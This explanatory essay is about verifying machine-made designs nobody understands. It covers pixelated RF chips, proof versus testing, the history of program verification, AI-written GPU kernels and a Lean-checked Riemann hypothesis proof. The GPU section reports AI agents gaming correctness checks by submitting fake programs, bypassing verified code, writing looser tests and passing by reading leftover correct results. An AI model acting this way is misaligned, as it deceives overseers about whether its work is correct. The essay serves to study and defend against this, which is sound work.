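# Verifying machine-made designs that no human understands

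## Designs that work without an explanation

An opaque design is one that no person can understand, even with the complete design in front of them. "Design" here means any complete description of something that someone can build, run or check, such as a circuit layout, a program or a mathematical proof written out for a computer. Computers now search through enormous numbers of candidate designs and return some that perform very well but that nobody can explain, including the engineers who set up the search. People then have to decide whether to rely on these designs, and on what grounds.

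Wireless chips are a good first case because the physics behind them dates from the nineteenth century and anyone with the right instruments can measure how well they work. In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a deep-learning method for designing radio-frequency chips in *Nature Communications*. They used a computer to draw the metal patterns that guide and radiate signals on a chip: antennas, filters, power splitters, and the structures that connect an amplifier's transistors to the outside. The patterns looked random, but the chips worked. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, said that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". MathWorks' *Can AI create better wireless chip designs than humans?* quotes this remark in full, but much of the press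 coverage included only the first half.

### How inverse design works

A radio engineer usually picks a known arrangement of parts, simulates it, adjusts a few lengths and widths, and simulates it again. In inverse design, she specifies the behaviour she wants, and a computer searches for a shape that has it.

The Princeton group first divided each structure into a grid of square pixels, each with two possible states, roughly metal or no metal. According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI, the grids ranged from 10 by 10 pixels for structures 200 micrometres across to 25 by 25 for structures 500 micrometres across. A 25-by-25 grid allows 2^625 patterns, or about 10^188, so nobody can try them all. Simulating even one pattern is slow because the software has to calculate how electric and magnetic fields spread through the metal.

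So the group simulated a sample of patterns and trained a convolutional neural network, a kind of network built for images, to predict the result from the picture alone. It mainly predicts the scattering parameters, which are numbers that state how much of a wave entering at one connection, or port, comes out at each of the others, and with what delay. Simulating the sample takes the most time. For a 25-by-25 grid, Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multiport Analytical Pixel Electromagnetic Simulator (MAPES)*, put it at 180,000 patterns and about 13 days on 400 processor cores. Once the network is trained, the program generates 4,000 random patterns, uses the network to predict how each would behave, keeps those closest to the target and alters them at random to make the next 4,000, and so on. For a structure 300 micrometres across, this search took about six minutes, against 21 days by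 traditional methods.

The group then had some of the designs manufactured in a standard 90-nanometre process, and in measurements they performed much as the network had predicted. One was a broadband amplifier for millimetre waves, the very high frequencies that some 5G networks use. *Princeton Leverages AI to Take On the Legwork of Wireless Chip Design* (James, 2025) describes it as having asymmetrical three-port structures. An earlier paper from the group, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), reports an amplifier with a "seemingly arbitrary-looking" output network that covered 30 to 94 gigahertz at a power-added efficiency of 16 to 24.7 per cent.

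A team in Finland and Sweden has published enough detail to follow one such search from end to end. Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026), in *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*, worked on a circuit board rather than a chip, with a grid of 15 by 15 pixels. Their amplifier is of the Doherty type, in which a main amplifier runs all the time, an auxiliary one joins in at high power, and a metal structure called the combiner merges the two outputs. The computer had to find the combiner. The team simulated 77,000 patterns at about 24 seconds each, four at a time, which took 129 hours. The search scored every candidate by the formula

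F = 1 / (e + 0.00001),

where e is the gap between the predicted and the wanted scattering parameters (the total error in their real parts or in their imaginary parts, whichever is larger). It ran for up to 240 rounds of 4,000 candidates. Simulating that many directly would have taken over two months.

F does not reward a pattern for being easy to understand. A pattern in which every strip of metal has a recognisable function scores the same as a scatter of squares with the same error. Scatters vastly outnumber tidy patterns among the 2^225 possibilities, so the search returns a scatter, as one would expect.

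### What nobody understands

Wilkins's *AI Designed an Alien Chip That Works, But Experts Can't Explain Why* reported that the Princeton researchers are "not entirely sure how" their chips work. BGR's *AI Designed Computer Chips So Complex That Humans Can't Understand Them* ended by saying that people still have to figure out how the chips work. Both are wrong if read as claims about physics. Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, determine how any pattern of metal responds to a wave, and the network's training examples came from electromagnetic simulation.

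Rao and colleagues show that little remains unexplained at that level. Instead of using the neural network, they place imaginary ports between neighbouring pixels and run one batch of simulations, about 3,500 for the 25-by-25 grid, to obtain a matrix that records how each port affects every other. Any pattern can then be described by listing which ports are connected and which are open, and a closed-form formula calculates the pattern's behaviour from that list. The results agree well with those of a full simulator and are 600 to 2,000 times faster to compute. Agreement between two calculations doesn't rule out that real chips deviate from both, but the Princeton chips behaved roughly as predicted when the group measured them.

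Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California design radio chips without a neural network. As Gruet reports in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026), their program starts from an ordinary shape such as a spiral and flips pixels at random on up to seven layers of metal. It runs a full simulation after each flip and keeps the change only if the circuit has improved. The designers have a complete physical calculation for every change they accept, but Chenna says "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work". Hashemi, who has designed such circuits for nearly 30 years, says he cannot explain why the computer's designs are better than his own.

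Both things can be true because calculating what a pattern does is different from explaining it. The calculation uses known physics to give the behaviour of this pattern, but not the reason for its shape. An explanation would be short enough to remember, and would let an engineer predict what happens if she moves an edge or needs a slightly different frequency, without running the simulator again. This fits Sengupta's contrast between the new patterns and classical designs, in which engineers put the elements together "piece by piece, so that the signal flows in the way we want". Nobody can tell from looking at a pixel pattern which piece sends the signal where.

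A design's pattern may be partly arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues ran their search for a single target and obtained two combiners with visibly different patterns, both of which came close to it. An engineer asked why the first board has its pattern could truthfully answer that the random search happened to end there.

Engineers can recover some understanding of a design after it is made. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics*, studied computer-designed components that sort light by wavelength on a chip. They computed how strongly each pixel influences the result, then built copies with small deliberate flaws of equal area in different places. At one of the two wavelengths, a flaw in the most sensitive spot caused a loss of about 57 per cent of the light, against 7 per cent for a flaw in an insensitive spot. The sensitive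 spots were places an optical engineer would recognise, such as the hub where the light divides and the sharply curved edges, while large areas hardly mattered. Designers can also ask for a more conventional layout from the start. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* describes later Princeton software with one mode for maximum performance and another for layouts closer to traditional ones, which are easier to analyse and debug. These chips are therefore hard to understand partly because designers choose to put performance first.

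### Four kinds of opacity

Other designs resist explanation for other reasons, and a remedy for one kind of opacity may do nothing for another.

Some designs are too long to read. Each step may be simple enough for a person to check, but no one lives long enough to check them all. The usual example is formal proofs, which are written so exactly that a program can check every step. One is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that stood open from 1859 until AI helped to prove it in November 2026. Hardware designs are also becoming too long to read. Nvidia's Hopper processors contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits, according to *AI Reinvents Chip Design* in Communications of the ACM.

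The pixel patterns are hard to understand because they have no parts with separate functions. Their size is not the obstacle, since a 15-by-15 layout is only 225 yes-or-no choices, about as much information as 28 typed characters. Engineers traditionally build a Doherty combiner as a chain of sections that match the transistors to the load, sections that cancel unwanted capacitance, and lines that adjust the timing. Each part has a purpose, and someone who understands the parts understands the whole chain. The combiner from Zhou and colleagues does all of these jobs in one patch of metal 27 millimetres across, and no region of the patch corresponds to any single job.

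A design can also use physical effects that its model leaves out. In the 1990s an evolutionary search on a reprogrammable chip produced a circuit that told two tones apart, apparently with the help of effects that the chip's digital description does not include. Studying only the description of such a circuit will never reveal how it works. Omitted effects also act on designs that do not exploit them. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, simulation predicted that one of the deliberate flaws would cause a loss of 1.5 decibels, or nearly 30 per cent of the light, at a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres. The built device lost 3.7 decibels, or well over half the light. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to rough edges and uneven etching, which their simulation of perfectly shaped devices did not include.

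Lastly, the behaviour of a design may depend on learned numbers. The network that Zhou and colleagues trained to stand in for the simulator has nearly 17 million adjustable numbers in the links between its five widest layers alone. Anyone can print them out, but none of them means anything by itself. Training set them all together, so no person decided what any one of them should do. This opacity is confined to the design tool, because the finished board contains metal and transistors but no neural network. Whoever simulates or measures the board can ignore how the network reached its predictions.

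### The terms, applied to an amplifier

A *specification* is an explicit statement of what a design must do and under which conditions. For the Princeton structures, it is a set of scattering parameters over a band of frequencies. Zhou and colleagues derived theirs from the transistors they had bought. The combiner had to present certain electrical impedances at 2.75 gigahertz so that the amplifier would stay efficient when its output dropped to about an eighth of full power.

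*Verification* means showing that a design meets its specification. These chips need it because the search also returns designs that fail; Sengupta warned of "pitfalls that still require human designers to correct". Zhou and colleagues checked the network's predictions against a full simulation of both combiners, then built and measured both amplifiers. At the reduced power level, the simulation predicted an efficiency above 60 per cent, but the amplifiers reached 55 per cent and slightly over 50 per cent. Whether they pass depends on the margin the specification allows, which is one reason to write the margin down beforehand.

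*Validation* is the separate check of whether a design that meets its specification also does what its users need. A mobile network needs an amplifier that keeps its signal out of the neighbouring channels. Zhou and colleagues had prioritised efficiency and output power over this requirement when they chose their target. When they fed the boards a realistic 5G-like signal, the power that leaked into the adjacent channel was about one three-hundredth of the signal's own power. They then deliberately distorted the input to cancel the amplifier's distortion, and the leakage fell below one part in a million. Even a combiner that matched its target impedances perfectly could have needed this correction.

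The *mechanism* of a thing is its parts and how they interact to produce its behaviour. An engineer can show the mechanism of a conventional combiner in a simple sketch. For a pixel pattern, she has the field at every point but no division into parts. The sensitivity maps from Park and colleagues provide a fragment of the mechanism for their optical devices.

*Reliability* is the probability that a design keeps meeting its specification over a stated amount of use under stated conditions. One measure of it is the *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), the chance that the design fails on a single use drawn at random from its real conditions of use. For an amplifier, a use might be one burst of transmission, and a failure might be a burst that leaks more than the rules allow. If the pfd is p and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With a pfd of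 one in 10,000, the chance of getting through 10,000 bursts without a failure is only 37 per cent.

The "real conditions of use" in that definition are described by the *operational profile*, the distribution of inputs and conditions that a design meets in use. For the amplifier, this is the mix of signals, frequencies, temperatures, supply voltages and antennas. A pfd depends on both the design and the profile, so the same amplifier will have one pfd in a laboratory and another on a mast in August. Zhou and colleagues tested two boards at a steady 28 volts, bolted to brass heat sinks, and measured efficiency at five frequencies. This is a sound way to measure efficiency, but it provides very little information about the pfd on the mast.

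Someone might still rely on such an amplifier because of a proof, a track record, or knowledge of its mechanism. A proof shows that the design meets its specification in every case the specification covers, provided the proof's mathematical model fits the real device. A record of use without failure is evidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is low, as long as the operational profile stays the same. An engineer who knows the mechanism can work out why the design succeeds and where it should fail, including under conditions nobody has tried.

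## What a proof shows and what a test shows

A proof about a design covers every input that satisfies the proof's assumptions, but it applies only to the object as described. Testing the real object shows how it behaved only for the inputs someone tried, at the times they tried them.

Someone who has a proof must still assume that the real object behaves like its description. The computer scientist Donald Knuth joked about this when he warned readers about bugs in some of his code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Relying on test results requires a different assumption, that the untried cases resemble the tried ones. Edsger Dijkstra, a founder of the theory of programming, wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". *When Formal Systems Kill* (Abramson and Pike, 2011) opens with both remarks.

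How well test results predict untested cases depends on the object. An amplifier's efficiency usually changes gradually with frequency, so measurements at 2.7 and 2.8 gigahertz are good evidence of its efficiency at 2.75. Programs lack this smoothness. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) compares testing a program to test-driving a car that handles beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. An experienced driver can predict from a short drive how an ordinary car will climb a hill, but no amount of driving under other conditions would reveal the problem with the leaves.

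### Adding two 64-bit numbers

Dijkstra's remark has an exception. If a design has a finite number of possible inputs and someone tries them all, the test is a proof, because no untried case is left. This requires that the output depend only on the current input. A circuit with memory may respond differently to the same input the second time, so the tester would also have to try every possible history of inputs. Trying every input on the circuit's description proves something about the description, but the same test on a physical chip shows only that this chip was right once for each input, at the temperature during the test.

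Exhaustive testing is practical for small designs and soon becomes impossible. Take a circuit that adds two whole numbers:

| Numbers to add | Possible input pairs | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| two 8-bit numbers | 2^16 = 65,536 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| two 16-bit numbers | 2^32, about 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| two 32-bit numbers | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 585 years |
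| two 64-bit numbers | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

A thousand machines could finish testing the 32-bit adder in seven months. For the 64-bit adder, an ordinary part of any modern processor, even a billion machines would need about 10^13 years, hundreds of times the age of the universe.

A proof takes a few lines. The simplest adder works like addition at school, with a chain of identical cells, one for each binary digit. A cell receives one digit from each number, a and b, and a carry c from the cell before it. It puts out a digit s and a new carry c′, and it works correctly if

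a + b + c = 2c′ + s.

Each of a, b and c is 0 or 1, so there are eight cases, and anyone can check them by hand. Now suppose that the first k cells add correctly. If A and B are the numbers formed by the last k digits of the two inputs, and S is the number formed by the k digits put out so far, this means that A + B = S + 2^k c, where c is the carry that the next cell will receive. That cell also receives the digits a and b, which are worth 2^k a and 2^k b. The total is then

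A + B + 2^k (a + b) = S + 2^k (a + b + c) = S + 2^k (2c′ + s) = (S + 2^k s) + 2^(k+1) c′.

The bracket on the right is the new output and c′ is the new carry, so k + 1 cells also add correctly. With no cells, there is nothing to add and the carry is 0, so the statement holds for zero cells and therefore for any number of cells. This proof needs only eight checks and a line of algebra instead of 10^38 tests, and it would also work for numbers of a million digits.

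This proof depends on knowing that the design is a chain of identical cells. If a computer search returned an adder with no such chain, a person or a program would have to find another proof. That proof might be long, and a reader might not learn from it why the adder has its shape, but it would still cover all 2^128 pairs.

### Proofs that nobody reads

People have proved programs correct for almost as long as there have been computers. According to McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, Alan Turing did it for a small program in 1948. In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published a logic for reasoning about programs. He hoped that once people had proved the program, its compiler (the software that translates it into machine instructions) and the hardware correct, they could predict results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".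 University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* collects this and similar statements by Hoare, along with the long dispute that followed.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification was bound to fail.

1. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. They explain it to colleagues, referee it, put it in their own words, generalise it and use it in other work. Formal logic plays almost no part.
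2. They do this only for proofs that are interesting and simple enough to read.
3. Proofs about programs are "long and involved but shallow". A proof for even a small program can fill dozens of pages, and nobody will read it.
4. Nobody can reuse such a proof either. Changing one line can wreck a program in ways no one can predict, so a proof about one program need not carry over even to a version that differs by a single line. Verifiers therefore have no reason to read each other's work.
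5. Without readers, a program proof cannot gain credibility over time. People either accept it on faith or don't accept it at all.

The evidence for the social process is good. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. De Millo and colleagues also describe an American and a Japanese group who obtained contradictory results about the same topological object, exchanged proofs, and could not find each other's mistakes. A third group then got the American result by another route, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. But this story supports machine checking equally well, because both proofs consisted largely of complicated calculation, and a program that checked each step might have found the error that skilled and motivated readers missed.

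De Millo and colleagues did consider such programs, and thought fully automatic verification was "out of the question". They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into a verifier and comes back hours later to 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that in reality the message would always be "NOT VERIFIED", because any large human artefact is imperfect.

Readers of the journal disagreed about the article from the start. Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, thanked the editors in *Letter to the Editor* (1979) for the first article he had enjoyed since he joined the society in 1973, and for showing him why he needn't wait for proofs of his programs. Lamport, in his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979) in the same issue, found some of the observations excellent and the conclusions wrong. He thought the article offered a false choice between ignoring verification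 altogether, as its sensible engineers did, and accepting a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

The prediction about the message has failed. Researchers have proved correct all the functions of seL4, the core of an operating system, and Paulson discusses what is left for them to test. In *A Polemical Overreach* (2019), Lipton looked back on the article after forty years. The editor of a collection of classic papers had just told him that a colleague wanted the article left out as a polemical overreach. The editor also pointed out that verification techniques are now widely used for hardware.

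A human reader may find mistakes in a proof and may also come to understand why the theorem is true. The argument went wrong by treating these as the same thing. A proof checker, the program that accepts or rejects a formal proof, is good at finding mistakes, however long or tedious the proof is. So the third premise, that nobody reads these proofs, can be true while the conclusion is false. People still have to decide whether to trust the checker, but they can focus on scrutinizing one program that is used for thousands of proofs. Ladkin, a specialist in system safety who reread the article in 2019, thought it "pretty accurate" on how mathematicians' proofs differ from the ones that program verification needs.

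De Millo and colleagues quote the mathematician Yuri Manin as saying that a good proof makes us wiser. A 20,000-line machine-checked proof doesn't make anyone wiser, so people will probably know that an opaque design meets its specification without knowing how.

They also objected that going from what people need, which is informal, to a program, which is formal, takes an informal step that no checker can verify. They added that agreement between a program and its specification is meaningful only if the two have independent origins. If a programmer keeps adjusting the specification after seeing what the program does, the two will eventually agree whether or not either is right. This worry has grown since 1979 because AI systems now often write both the program and the specification.

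They also noticed that engineers were already relying on programs that worked "for no reason that anyone knows". One example was Reverse Cuthill-McKee, an algorithm that rearranges large tables of numbers to make them easier to compute with. For years programmers knew from experience that it was far better than the plain version, and only later did an ordinary informal proof show why. Programmers had been right to rely on its track record in the meantime.

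### Proofs about machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988), which would apply even to a short proof that everybody had read. He held that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures. But a program running on a computer, he argued, is part of a physical process, and a completely reliable method for guaranteeing what it will do is "not even a theoretical possibility".

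Three of Fetzer's critics, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, summarised his argument in three steps. According to Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), Fetzer accepted the summary, provided that the first step was understood as the verifiers' own view.

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee by mathematics how a program will perform.
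2. Mathematics can do this for algorithms, which no machine can execute, but not for programs, which machines can.
3. Where no guarantee is to be had, efforts to provide one gain little and may do much harm.

The argument depends mainly on the second step. Fetzer justified it by saying that a computer is a complex causal system, and that people can know how a causal system behaves only from experience, so their knowledge of it is always uncertain. Although a proof about abstract objects can be conclusive, a conclusion about physical objects can only be as good as the evidence that they fit the premises.

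*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), signed by ten well-known researchers, attacked the first step of Fetzer's argument. It said that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee, and that the journal should not have printed an article so "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer replied that the position he was attacking was not a straw man, because Hoare held it. Hoare had indeed called programming an exact science, in which pure deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it. But he had been more careful than either side made him sound. In a letter to Barwise, the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that in 1986 Hoare had called computers mathematical machines and programs mathematical expressions, then admitted of such claims that "all the actual evidence is against them".

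Bevier, Smith and Young answered the second step by considering the computer's smallest parts. A physical AND gate does not always behave like the logical function of the same name, but the difference is very small. They argued that denying any useful connection between the two would mean denying that mathematics can describe anything physical, which would rule out physics as well as program verification. Barwise largely agreed. He thought the gap Fetzer had found, between a mathematical model and the thing it models, exists wherever people apply mathematics. He thought models of computers are better than most because people built the computers and know quite well how they work.

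Ladkin (2019) gave a shorter reply in *Fetzer*. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and a specification can be so weak that it is true whatever happens. Every program meets such a specification, including one running on a physical machine, so verification is possible. This refutes Fetzer's claim in its most literal form, but it does not help anyone who wants to rely on a program, because a specification that excludes nothing gives no information about what the program will do.

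Fetzer was right that no proof guarantees the behaviour of a physical machine, but no test does either, since a chip that passed on Monday may fail on Tuesday. Anyone who gave up proofs for this reason would have to give up tests too. In his reply to the ten researchers, Fetzer claimed less than the third step suggests. He said that verification was not useless, but that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing completely. Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, told him that the team still tests code whose correctness the proof assumes, configurations the proof leaves out, speed and timing, how seL4 works with other software, and whether its interface is the one people intended.

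The size of Fetzer's gap differs greatly between designs. Engineers build digital circuits so that small variations in voltage don't change a 0 into a 1, and the abstract description therefore fits them very well. The simulation was a poorer fit for the optical components that Park and colleagues built, since one of them lost far more light than predicted. Even if someone had proved that the simulated shape met its specification, the physical component would not have met it. Fetzer's point is a practical reason to measure pixelated chips and optics. It is also a reason to keep testing programs that run on ordinary processors, but not to doubt that proofs about them are useful.

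### GPU programs written by AI

Graphics processors do most of the calculation for modern AI. The programs that run on them divide a job among thousands of threads that work at the same time, and AI systems now write many of these programs. KernelBench is a set of 250 such programming tasks. Its correctness test runs each program on a few random inputs and compares the outputs with those of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found that the test accepts some incorrect programs and rejects some correct ones.

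One task is Softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers x into positive fractions that add up to 1:

y_i = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + e^(x_2) + … + e^(x_N)).

KernelBench applies softmax to 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers each. The outputs in a row add up to 1, so they average 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10^-6. But the test allows an error of 10^-4 in each output, about forty times the average output. A program that skipped half of its outputs passed the test. So did one that stored every value one place too far to the right, and one in which threads could read data before other threads had finished writing it.

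Martínez and Sorensen prove that a program that fills the output with zeros also passes. The test draws its inputs between 0 and 1, so each e^(x_i) lies between 1 and e, about 2.72. The sum of N such numbers is at least N, so no correct output can exceed e/N, about 7 × 10^-6. Zero is therefore always within the tolerance. A program that writes 0.00005 in every position, about twenty times the average correct value, passes for the same reason. This holds for any inputs between 0 and 1, so running the test a million more times with new random numbers would not expose these programs. A smaller table would expose them. When Martínez and Sorensen tried one, two of the faulty programs produced errors of more than 6 × 10^-4.

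The opposite mistake was rejecting a matrix multiplication program whose formula was right. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, and the textbook program computes the products one after another and adds each to a running total. On a task with about a million products per output, its results differed from PyTorch's by as much as 53.5, so the test rejected it. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so each time the program adds a small product to a large total, it rounds some digits away. PyTorch adds in a different order and so rounds differently. When Martínez and Sorensen changed only the summation, to a method called Kahan summation that keeps track of what rounding has removed, the largest difference fell to about 0.03.

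They say that one cannot tell in advance which of the two original answers is closer to the truth. The Kahan summation result suggests that PyTorch's answer was closer, since that method is designed to be accurate and its answer nearly matched PyTorch's. If so, the test rejected an algebraically correct program with rather inaccurate arithmetic. Whether it should have depends on how much accuracy the user needs, which KernelBench expresses only through its tolerance.

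Better tests could fix some of this by varying the size and range of the inputs, but they could hardly catch a program that computes Softmax correctly except when certain hidden values appear in the input. If the trigger is 128 particular bits, random testing at a billion tries a second would take about 10^22 years on average to hit it, as with the adder. AI systems already look for ways to pass tests without doing the work. Some have submitted programs that compute nothing and pass because the test reads their answer from memory that still holds the correct result.

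So Martínez and Sorensen had AI agents write proofs as well as programs. They used Kuiper, a framework in which the programmer writes the specification and the proof alongside the code. A verifier checks them before Kuiper translates the program into ordinary GPU code. The proof for the textbook matrix multiplication shows that after l steps of the loop, the running total equals the sum of the first l products. This is true at the start, when both are zero, and each step keeps it true, so after the last step the total is the complete sum. Like the argument for the adder, this one holds whatever numbers the matrices contain.

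The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude models, first wrote a program and put it through KernelBench's test, because testing takes little effort and there is no point in trying to prove a program correct if it obviously fails. Then they wrote the specification and the proof, and used the verifier's error messages to correct them. They needed human help with some of the harder programs, and a person reviewed every result. They produced verified programs for all 100 tasks of Level 1, the part of KernelBench that consists of single operations. An earlier system, ProofWright, which adds proofs to GPU code that an AI has already written, had shown that the program computes the right function for 14 per cent of those tasks.

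### What the Kuiper proofs leave open

Most of the proofs put no limit on rounding error. For simple operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, the specification fixes the output exactly. Martínez and Sorensen count 14 such tasks, though their task-by-task list marks 22. For the others, including matrix multiplication and Softmax, the proof shows that the program would be correct if computers calculated with perfect precision. The running total and the Kahan sum both satisfy that specification, so the verifier cannot distinguish a program that differs from PyTorch by 53.5 from one that differs by 0.03. KernelBench's much-criticised test distinguished them immediately. Someone who needs accurate results would want the proof to rule out skipped outputs and hidden triggers, and the test to measure the rounding errors on realistic data.

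The proofs are also not quite complete. In Kuiper, the command "admit" makes the verifier accept a step without proof. Martínez and Sorensen search the agents' work for such commands, but Kuiper itself still uses them for a few technical steps about which threads can use which resources. Small pieces of unverified code connect each program to the rest of the computer. The proofs don't cover speed, and the verified programs are still slower than the best hand-written ones.

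Someone also had to check that the agents were proving the right thing. Early on, the agents repeatedly submitted fakes, such as programs that just called PyTorch or code that bypassed the verified part. Some wrote their own versions of the test with looser tolerances. An agent can also write a specification that is too weak, so a person reads each one. This is much less work than reading the proof, because a specification can be as short as "the output is the matrix product of the inputs". Reading the specification is also the informal step that De Millo and colleagues described, and a later section covers what happens when people get it wrong.

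A verification result's *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the result to hold. For a Kuiper program, this includes the verifier, the software that translates the program into GPU code, the GPU's own compiler, and the assumptions about how the hardware behaves. Any of these can contain errors, and proof checkers have had soundness bugs, which let them accept proofs of false statements. But all 100 programs share the same trusted base, so fixing a bug there fixes it for all of them. KernelBench's tolerance of 10^-4, by contrast, has to suit each task separately, and it did not suit Softmax.

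## Machine-checked proofs too long for anyone to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, put a four-page note and a very large set of files on his website. The files contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. Experts usually find the mistake by reading the paper, but Alpöge released the proof only as code in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, a machine-generated draft in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take one person almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

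The Lean version has about 17 million lines, and nobody has read that either. But a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.)

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

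and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

### How Lean checks a step

In Lean, a proof is a piece of data, and a small program called the kernel checks whether it proves the stated theorem. Suppose a number n is defined as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. To prove that 3 is odd, the author supplies k = 1. The kernel calculates 2 × 1 + 1, gets 3, and accepts the proof. If the author supplies k = 2, the kernel gets 5 and rejects the proof.

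Larger proofs combine smaller ones. Say the kernel has already accepted the theorem that the square of every odd number is odd, and an author wants to apply it to 3. She supplies the theorem, the number 3 and the proof that 3 is odd. The kernel then does the following:

1. It puts 3 in place of n in the theorem, which gives "if 3 is odd, then 3² is odd".
2. It works out what the supplied proof proves and compares this with "3 is odd".
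3. If they match, it accepts the combination as a proof of "3² is odd".

Almost everything the kernel does is substituting, unfolding definitions, calculating and comparing. None of this requires knowing where the proof is going.

Authors rarely write out the small steps that Lean's kernel checks. A much larger part of Lean translates their shorthand into those steps, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains. Mistakes in the translation do no harm if the kernel catches them. The same is true of mistakes by whoever wrote the proof, which is why Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, consider the arrangement a natural fit for AI. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI such as Claude wrote the proof.

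### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any proof that someone says Lean has checked: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. He wrote Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) because OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Buzzard thought the code was important evidence, but that if an AI wrote it, someone had to run some tests first. He disagreed both with readers who thought that the papers with code must be right and with those who thought the code was nearly worthless because Lean has known bugs and AI systems tend to cheat on tests.

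Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge did not write it, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. In ordinary notation, it reads: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2, …, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The second condition excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value but Mathlib assigns one because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. A person can compare these conditions with a textbook in a minute. For other theorems, mistranslation into Lean is a serious risk, and a later section discusses it.

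**Compilation.** Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged his checks at MIT hour by hour. All 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the proof, compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. Dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same output, so readers don't have to take Sutherland's word for the results. This matters because he ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that one rebuild, on a machine with no network, matched in all of more than 61.5 billion bytes.

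**Axioms.** A Lean author can declare any statement an axiom, and the kernel then accepts it without proof. Someone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by assuming it. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and Alpöge's main theorems depend only on the three that ordinary mathematics in Lean uses. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second allows choosing an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third allows treating related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.

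**The match between statement and proof.** According to Lean's reference manual, the blue ticks beside a finished theorem mean that it follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. The ticks would still appear if an imported file had changed the meaning of "zeta", so Sutherland confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in use were identical to the official ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities also wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independently written programs then compared this statement with the theorem Alpöge had proved, and both found a match.

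Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious program might interfere with the checking. The verifiers therefore exported the finished proof from Lean as a data file of about 61.6 billion bytes that contains nothing to execute. They then gave this file to other checkers, which code hidden in the original could not affect.

**Several checkers.** People have written Lean kernels in different programming languages, in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others. Four had passed judgement by the evening of 20 November:

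| Checker | Written in | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | C++ | each module separately | accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | Rust | the whole export | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Lean | the whole export | accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
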